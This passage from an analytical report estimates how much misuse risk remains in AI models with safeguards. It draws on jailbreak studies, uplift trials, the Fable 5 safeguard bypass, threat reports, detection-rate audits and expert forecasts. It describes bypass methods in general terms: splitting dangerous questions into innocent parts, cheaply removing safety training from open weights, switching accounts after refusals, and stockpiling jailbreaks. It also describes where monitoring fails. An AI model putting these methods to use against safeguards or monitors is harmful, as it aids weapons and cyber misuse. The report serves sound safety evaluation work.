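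Here s is the share of people who get past the safeguards, and pⱼ is their chance of success with jailbroken answers, which may be worse than the model's normal answers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that full help raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If one person in ten gets past the safeguards and jailbroken answers raise the chance only to 0.4%, the average uplift falls from 0.4 percentage points to 0.03.

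Each of the three quantities comes from a different study with different people and tasks. The formula also assumes that everyone the safeguards stop gets no help. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because a model may look safe only because it is weak, and the same safeguards may fail on a stronger model.

Amazon's follow-up to the radiological result provides a little direct evidence. Amazon trained the model against the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that a repeat of the test no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the right experiment, but the paper's conclusion gives no figures for it, so the reduction could have been small. A fall in uplift from 11% of the scale to 9% would be enough to drop below the threshold. The test also relied on ordinary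 volunteers, who do not arrive with a working jailbreak as some attackers would. A trial could cover such attackers by giving some participants a jailbreak that red-teamers had already found.

Participants with access to models in Zhang and colleagues' study used them with safeguards in place, and 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The study shows that novices can gain a lot of relevant skill without triggering a safeguard, but the researchers go too far in concluding that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. Participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some, and many of the questions were ones a legitimate scientist might ask, so the safeguards may never have been meant to block them. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections.

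### Do jailbroken answers get worse?

If jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, pⱼ is well below p₁ and a successful jailbreak matters less. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 91%, and that more capable models lost at least as much as weaker ones.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, suggests that jailbreaking does little to weaken the most capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% and got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers.

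The two findings conflict less than they seem. The earlier study included older, weaker models and mathematical problems, and the later one also found that jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that require more reasoning. Many of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and weak models often fail to decode it. The later result is the better guide for current models. It also goes against its authors' commercial interest, since they advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

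Small losses in accuracy can still compound over a long project. If an attacker needs 30 correct answers and the model normally gets 90% of such questions right, the chance that all 30 are right is about 4%. A 7.7% loss in accuracy cuts this to about 0.4%, and a 2% loss cuts it to about 2%. An attacker who can spot and correct mistakes loses less, but a novice probably can't do that. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. All the main benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, so the effect on weeks of practical advice remains unclear.

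### Help spread over many harmless-looking requests

An attacker may not need a jailbreak, because they can often split a dangerous question into parts that look innocent and use a weaker model without safeguards to combine the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refused, weak open models got wrong, and strong models without effective safeguards agreed on. The table gives the share of these questions answered correctly.

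| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Split into harmless-looking parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting the questions into parts made the biggest difference for GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. It refused nearly all of the original questions but answered about 48% of the parts. A developer that measured only the attack success rate on openly harmful requests would have missed most of this weakness.

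The absolute numbers are less reliable. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing gets some of them right, and the answer key is what three AI models agreed on, without confirmation from experts. The researchers also selected questions that the weak models got wrong, which makes the strong models' contribution look larger than it would on a typical question. All the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the study is good evidence that s should include people who never send a request that looks harmful. To catch them, a developer has to look for patterns across a user's requests.

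### Uplift over what?

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% with the web alone, 2% with the best open-weight model, and 3% with a new commercial model. The new model's uplift is two percentage points over the web and one over the open-weight model. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the uplift over the rival's model is zero. All three figures are correct, and a developer can publish whichever it prefers.

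Hong and colleagues compared their models with the web, as did Amazon. That baseline is stable and measures what AI contributes as a whole, but it no longer matches what an attacker has. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show. Reflection compared Beam with a rival's model, which measures what one more release adds. The dispute over whether Fable 5 added anything to existing tools was also about the baseline.

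Comparisons with last year's models can also hide risk that builds up in small steps. If each of five successive models raises the chance of success by 10% over the one before, the chance with the fifth is 61% above the starting point.

The misuse risk from a rival's model depends on both its ability and its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. But the model was clearly weaker than the best US models. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so for an average of 20. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models.

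The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards disabled. An attacker who can jailbreak the best US models still gets much more help from them than from Kimi K3, the open alternative. Kimi K3 may be more useful to an attacker whom those safeguards stop. Anyone who can jailbreak several models will prefer the one that gives the most help relative to the effort of jailbreaking it.

That advantage may not last. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from UK AISI that defenders have only a short window before today's leading cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. In the example above, once an open-weight model also gives a 3% chance of success, the commercial model's uplift over it falls to zero. The developer can then report less marginal risk, even though attackers are better off than before.

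### The worst case for published weights

Post-mitigation tests are weak evidence of what determined attackers could do once a model's weights are public, because its safety training is then much easier to undo, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Undoing it may also be cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a second-hand account, reports that removing an earlier Kimi model's safety training cost about $500 and left nearly all of its abilities intact.

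The better test is therefore to remove the safeguards first. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the normal model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts. The altered model remained well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

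Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, a commercial model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. They had also halved some of the biology data in the model's original training, but found no sign that this had reduced its biological ability.

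This is much stronger evidence about an open model than a refusal rate, but it measures the model's test scores, not what people can do with it. It also gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since someone may find a better way to train the model after release.

Reflection's results for Beam show the gap between the two kinds of evidence. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while most of the other open models in the comparison refused 35.9% or fewer. It also scored highest of all 13 models on practical questions about human pathogens, at 61%, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 60%. Since the two models have such similar knowledge, Beam's lower score in the human trial may be partly due to its refusals, or simply to chance. An attacker who trains the refusals away would eliminate any part of the difference that they caused.

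## What deployed models reveal

Bounties and uplift trials rely on stand-ins for attackers. Once a model is released, how real attackers use it is the most direct evidence of residual risk. But developers can miss misuse, and the cases they detect may never be published.

### Fable 5's suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11 about a report in which its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable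 way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Everyone involved agreed on roughly what the model had done. The Amazon researchers gave it open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and it produced repairs that also revealed where the flaws were. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by founder Katie Moussouris, argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need exactly this help. Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review the Amazon report.

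Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but said they had only got the model to do work that is probably harmless and that the company blocks as a precaution. It added that weaker models could find the same flaws.

The government was worried about the model behind the safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" for treating the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

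The parties therefore disagreed more about how serious the break was than about whether it had occurred. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers added little. But it doesn't address the government's worry that people who could get harmless help past the safeguards might also get dangerous help. A direct test would apply the same technique to the requests the safeguards are meant to stop and count how often it works.

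Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the controls, which said that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Luta Security acknowledges that Moussouris' fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. The number of signatories shows that defenders value the model, but it is much weaker evidence about how serious this break was. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but did not say what an attacker would gain.

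Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker can try others. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses them, the new classifier does little to hinder an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding. These mainly affect programmers and defenders, and Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

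### Documented misuse

The Amazon researchers meant no harm. The main public sources on malicious use are threat reports, in which developers describe operations they have shut down. In November 2025, Anthropic published what it called the first reported case of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage, a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to run attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, using AI this way. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

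These cases show beyond reasonable doubt that people use released models in serious attacks. They are weaker evidence of uplift, since nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done without the model. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but criminals were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI. The cases are also not typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. An elaborate operation can also do little damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one, built around a supposed think tank, that appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

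Anthropic's September report also includes five biological cases, which the company believes are the first any AI developer has made public. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. The classifiers kept that work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards seem to have reduced uplift as intended in this case.

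A platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models began using a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A developer that looked only at its own traffic might count the diverted prompts as a success, although the scientists may have got the same help elsewhere.

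Interviews with former members of terrorist groups can also provide evidence. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders, with 30 to 50 people in one session. When a model refused a request, trained users worked around it, asked their trainers for help or changed accounts.

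This matters for the estimate of s, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Most tests treat attackers as individuals with no help or resources, whereas these users had teachers, spare accounts and colleagues to share methods with. If one trained unit answers questions for a whole faction, the faction needs only one person who can get past a safeguard.

The interviews are weaker evidence about harm. Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember, and the 27 interviewees are not a random sample of the group. They described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but Juelich does not measure how much AI contributed or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The training sessions took place between 2023 and 2025, and the study does not assess the latest safeguards. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's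 effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the interviewees' accounts.

### The missing denominator

A count of detected cases depends as much on the detector as on the attackers:

detected cases = real cases × detection rate

If a developer finds 20 serious cases of misuse in a year, the true total is 25 at a detection rate of 80% and 1,000 at a rate of 2%. A rise in the number of cases found could mean more misuse or better detection.

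Statistics on banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), more than 16 times as many. This doesn't necessarily mean that misuse rose 16-fold, because Claude may have had many more users and the grounds for a ban seem to have widened. In 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, while its 2026 description also covers breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions.

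An account doesn't always correspond to one person, either. In its September report, Anthropic links nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a single campaign to copy Claude's abilities, run by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In one of the biological cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of bans could therefore be far above or far below N, the number of serious attempts.

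For a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic picked 832 of the accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to assess the attackers' techniques. It concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. That is plausible, but the selection may exaggerate how common extensive use is, because someone who uses a model for many stages of an attack leaves more evidence than someone who asks two questions.

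### Planted cases and audits

A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate attackers on the live system, without telling the people who monitor it, and counting how many of these planted cases the monitoring catches. If it catches 150 of 200, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. If the developer also found 60 real cases in the same period, the estimated total number of real cases is about 80, with a range of 74 to 87 that accounts only for sampling error in the planted test.

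The larger error comes from assuming that the planted cases resemble the real ones. Suppose there are 100 real attackers, and monitoring catches 90% of the 50 who are careless and 10% of the 50 who are careful. The developer then detects 50 attackers, 45 of them careless. If its testers imitate the attackers it knows about, most planted cases will be careless too. If all of them were, the developer would estimate a detection rate of 90% and a total of about 56 attackers instead of 100. Developers should therefore report detection rates separately for testers who try to hide and testers who don't.

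Outsiders can run such tests too. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to obtain plans for conventional attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them each time, and each platform produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours.

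The testers succeeded on all four platforms. If testers like these had only a 47% chance of succeeding on each platform, they would succeed on all four about 5% of the time, so their true chance is probably higher. This result is not enough to rank the platforms, because each faced a single test and the scenarios differed. It also provides little evidence about safeguards against biological weapons. The safeguards on all four platforms reacted to something suspicious but did not prevent the plan, so a detection rate has to specify what counts as detection.

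Planted cases can only test for kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. To look for other kinds, a developer can audit traffic that its monitoring did not flag. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a month and investigators confirm 500 as malicious. Auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find none that are malicious. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged conversations could still be malicious, which is 30,000 conversations. The monitoring could be catching all of the misuse or less than 2% of it. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least half, the auditors would have to read about 600,000 unflagged conversations and find no malicious ones.

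Auditors can save work by sampling the unflagged conversations that came closest to triggering the classifier. If they review 10,000 of the million most suspicious and find five malicious ones, the monitoring probably missed about 500 among that million. If it caught 500 overall, its detection rate is at most about 50%. This method can expose poor monitoring but can't confirm that monitoring is good, because the cleverest misuse may look ordinary and fall outside the suspicious group.

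Audits also require access to the content of conversations. The platform that served the life scientists used a service under which Anthropic retains no data, so Anthropic could not see what they asked. Even when auditors can read a conversation, they cannot always tell whether it is misuse. In two of Anthropic's biological cases, researchers redesigned toxins in projects that they presented as largely therapeutic. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Two auditors could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the classifier had missed anything. Anthropic concludes that the safest way to offer such abilities is to vet the users.

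As with two red teams, a developer can check its detection against an independent source, by counting how many of the groups known to a government or a researcher it had already noticed. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the security expert Rebecca Hersman proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine what they know. The Boko Haram interviews would have suited such a comparison. In their statements to the newspaper, OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards in general terms and did not say whether they had detected any of these users.

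### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if attackers are rare. Let b be the share of users who are malicious, d the detection rate, and f the share of innocent users whom the classifier flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged users who are malicious = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that 100 of 10 million users are malicious, and that a classifier flags 99% of malicious users and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag 99 malicious users and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be malicious. At ten minutes per user, human reviewers would need nearly 17,000 hours to check them all. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of innocent users flagged to about 1,000, and about one flagged user in eleven would then be malicious.

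False alarm rates are also lower per request than per user. The production classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' study refused only 0.05% of traffic. If nearly all of those refusals were mistakes and were spread randomly across requests, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being refused at least once. A developer that bans people after a single flag would lose many good customers, so most monitoring has to look for repeated flags or other signs of bad intent. An attacker who needs only one or two answers therefore has a better chance of going unnoticed.

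Appeals provide little information about wrongful bans. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or 0.14% of the bans and about 4% of the appeals. Neither percentage is the false alarm rate, because innocent users may open a new account instead of appealing, and guilty users may appeal too. To measure that rate, Anthropic would have to investigate a random sample of all bans, whether or not the users had appealed.

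The same arithmetic explains much of the anger over Fable 5. If nearly everyone who asks a model to repair code is a programmer or a defender, a classifier that blocks more of these requests will mostly stop legitimate work. The extra blocking can still be worthwhile when a single missed request could lead to a catastrophe, but it is much harder to justify when a weaker model gives the same answer.

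### What silence shows

In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that time.

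How strongly the absence of known cases supports the safeguards depends on how many cases would have appeared if the safeguards made no difference. Suppose Anthropic disrupted 20 cyber operations in the whole period, a quarter of them while Fable 5 was on sale, and that attackers would have used Fable 5 for a tenth of those. We would then expect 0.5 cases, with a 61% chance of seeing none. With 200 operations, we would expect five cases, with a less than 1% chance of seeing none. Without the real numbers, we can't tell which situation we are in. Investigations also take time, so some misuse from the summer may come to light later.

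The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence still. If Fable 5's first five months of public use pass without a catastrophic attack, the rule of three still permits a rate of up to about seven such attacks a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but that is because such attacks have historically been rare, which has nothing to do with Fable 5's safeguards. Five months without an attack also barely help us choose between more realistic rates, since the chance of seeing no attack in that time is 96% at a rate of one every ten years and 99.6% at one every hundred years.

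A lack of reported misuse is much stronger evidence of low risk when the misuse would be frequent and quickly visible. If a model made a common type of fraud much easier, banks would probably notice within months. But spies try to stay unnoticed, and a group working on a biological weapon may have no visible results for years.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a further reason for doubt. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, while waiting gives the attacker access to a more capable model. The post assumes that a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months, and that its value, if it works, grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

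2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The attacker's expected value is highest after a wait of Δ = h / ln 2 − τ, or with no wait if that is negative. With the post's doubling time of τ = 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of h = 2 months does best to use it at once. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If many attackers reasoned this way, the jailbreaks we see today would make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

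The argument is sound, but the model leaves out most of the reasons an attacker might not wait. A criminal may need money now, a spy may have a target now, and either may fear that someone else will use the same jailbreak first. An attacker can also use a jailbreak sparingly and keep most of its future value. The advice becomes absurd for long-lived jailbreaks. The post mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for about five years, and under this formula an attacker should leave a jailbreak with a five-year half-life unused for almost seven years.

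The post calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Such evidence would be hard to find, because few breaks would be observed whether safeguards were strong or attackers were saving their jailbreaks for later. Researchers can at least measure how long jailbreaks last by trying each newly reported technique on older versions of the same system. Attackers could have been saving a technique for a year only if it works on last year's version, so if most new techniques fail on that version, few could have been stockpiled for that long. Jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue reportedly worked on Fable 5, which suggests that at least some techniques carry over to new models.

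## Risk models and expert forecasts

Red teams, uplift trials and monitoring each provide evidence about one or two of the factors that determine residual risk. To estimate the expected harm from a release, analysts combine the factors in a risk model and ask experts for the values nobody can measure.

The simple formula leaves out the time that safeguards cost an attacker. Clymer and colleagues built their model around that cost.

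### Safeguards as lost time

The model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts if the person works on it for more than two weeks. Experts on the threat estimate four inputs:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the average damage from a success
- f(t), how the time that people invest in an attempt is distributed
- p_none(t), the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds without the model

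The risk without the model is then

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, whether they give up after a month or work for years. The risk with the safeguarded model has the same form, and the uplift is the difference between the two:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

The preprint's first equation has p_pre, the curve for the model without safeguards, where p_none belongs. This must be a misprint, because it would make the uplift equal to the risk with safeguards minus the risk without them, which can never be above zero, however dangerous the model is.

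The experts estimate p_pre(t) from capability tests, which can include uplift trials. To get from p_pre to p_post, the developer needs a red team. Testers try to obtain answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get each number of answers. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per week if nothing stood in the way, and E(r) the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Work that would have taken r/Q weeks now takes r/Q + E(r) weeks, so

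p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker gets equally far, but later.

Account bans need to be evaluated separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts find few jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their score. To set the size of the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

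If every answer needs its own jailbreak, E(r) keeps growing with the number of requests, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. If finding it takes three weeks, someone prepared to work for a year loses only 6% of the year.

The last equation can overstate the benefit of safeguards. If they were impossible to bypass, the equation would imply that the attacker never makes any progress, and that releasing the model therefore reduces the risk that existed before. A real attacker would give up on the model and use other tools, so analysts should never let p_post fall below p_none.

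Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The first assumption, which the simple formula also makes, is harder to defend.

### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that there are 5 attempts a year and that each success kills 1,000 people. Four in five people invest 10 weeks and the rest invest 50. For every week of useful work with the model, getting past the safeguards takes another week and a half. Someone with 50 weeks therefore gets as far as an unhindered person would in 20, and someone with 10 weeks gets as far as an unhindered person would in 4. Their chances of success might be:

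| Time invested | Share of attempts | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50 weeks | 20% | 5% | 16% | 7.5% |
| Average | | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the averages by 5 attempts and 1,000 deaths gives 50 expected deaths a year without the model, 200 with the unguarded model and 75 with the safeguarded one. The unguarded model adds 150 deaths and the safeguarded model adds 25, so the safeguards remove 83% of the added risk. The remaining added risk comes entirely from the patient fifth of attackers, and a red-team exercise that lasts a few days would provide little evidence about them.

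Changing one input by a factor of ten shows which results depend on it:

| | Added deaths without safeguards | Added deaths with safeguards | Share removed by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 | 25 | 83% |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 5 | 1,500 | 250 | 83% |
| 10,000 deaths per success instead of 1,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 83% |
| 0.1% chance of success without the model instead of 1% | 195 | 70 | 64% |

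The number of attempts and the damage per success are the hardest inputs to estimate. They change the estimated death toll but not the share of added risk that the safeguards remove. That share depends on how well attackers would do without the model, so the dispute over the right baseline for uplift also affects claims about safeguards.

When a risk model multiplies several inputs, their errors compound. If analysts know three of the inputs only to within a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, they know the product only to within a factor of about 50.

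### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The analysis so far assumes that the safeguards stay as strong as they were in testing. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak appears after release and the model behaves from then on as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, attempts start at random dates and proceed at the slower, safeguarded pace. When the jailbreak appears, each person keeps the progress made so far and continues at the faster pace possible without safeguards.

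In the example, the risk would take three months after the jailbreak to exceed the developer's threshold, because a misuse attempt takes time even with the model's full help. The hypothetical developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of detecting the problem, so the risk never reaches the threshold.

The three-month figure results from the chosen settings and depends heavily on how close to the threshold the developer starts. Suppose that after a jailbreak the added risk in our example rises steadily from 25 to 150 deaths a year over six months. The risk passes a threshold of 100 after 3.6 months, but a threshold of 50 after only 1.2 months. A developer that releases a model with little margin below the threshold may have no time to react.

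The one-month period also starts only when the developer notices the jailbreak. If the lag is three months, a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for more than two months leaves no margin, although a secret jailbreak would help fewer people than the simulation assumes. A widely shared jailbreak might prompt many people to start attempts at the same time, which the simulation doesn't capture because it holds the number and timing of attempts fixed.

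Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that a company can withdraw even a flagship model at short notice, at least when a government forces it to. Even a fast response could come too late for attacks that take hours or days, such as some cyber attacks, and Clymer and colleagues leave these as an open problem. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer restrict access to it.

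### The argument around the model

Clymer and colleagues place the calculation inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim is that the safeguarded model does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm. Three claims support it:

1. Only one route to harm, such as a particular kind of weapon, could push the risk above the threshold.
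2. On that route, testing gives a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and the developer will act within a month if the estimate gets too high.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Each of these depends on narrower claims that a critic can check. The developer has to show, for instance, that its red-teamers are better at evading safeguards than the novices it worries about. The paper proposes hiring specialists, paying them large sums if they succeed, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. The developer should also keep testing after release, and buy jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

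Some of the other claims have much less evidence behind them. "Expert assessment" is the only support listed for the claims that the test requests are representative and that the model's inputs are cautious. A safety case makes this reliance on expert judgment easy to see without reducing it.

Critics can also test the argument against actual events. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractor traffic for almost a year, so a safety case for that traffic would have failed on the third claim.

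### What experts forecast

If so much depends on expert judgement, it matters what experts think and how often they are right. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

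| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows imply that the protective measures would together remove about 90% of the added risk. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. The figures don't show how much of the reduction comes from the safeguards on AI. Companies also still publish the weights of capable models such as Kimi K3, so one of the conditions isn't met. The experts' answers are evidence that they think good safeguards would help a great deal, but they were assuming protection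 against jailbreaks, not assessing whether existing safeguards provide it.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. If the experts' estimates are right, the risk is now 1.5% instead of 0.3%. However, they badly misjudged when a model would pass the test, so they may also have misjudged how much passing it would raise the risk.

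A later survey suggests that forecasters, who had underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, overestimated how much models would help beginners at a laboratory bench. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the three central tasks without models and 27% with them. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%, though the groups were small.

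Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate. That may be reasonable, since the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts moved closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence that their forecasts had become more accurate. The definition of the risk also included accidental releases, so even a perfect forecast would not measure misuse alone.

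Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial produced different results. If 5% of people with models succeeded, the median forecast was an annual risk of 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded and to 1.3% if half did. Each additional percentage point of success in the laboratory adds about 0.02 percentage points to the forecast. This is the most direct link available between an uplift trial and harm to society, and a developer could use it to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. If safeguards cut the success rate in such a trial from 25% to 10%, the forecast would fall from 0.7% to about 0.4%. However, the forecasts are medians of very different opinions, and nobody has run the trial with safeguards switched on.

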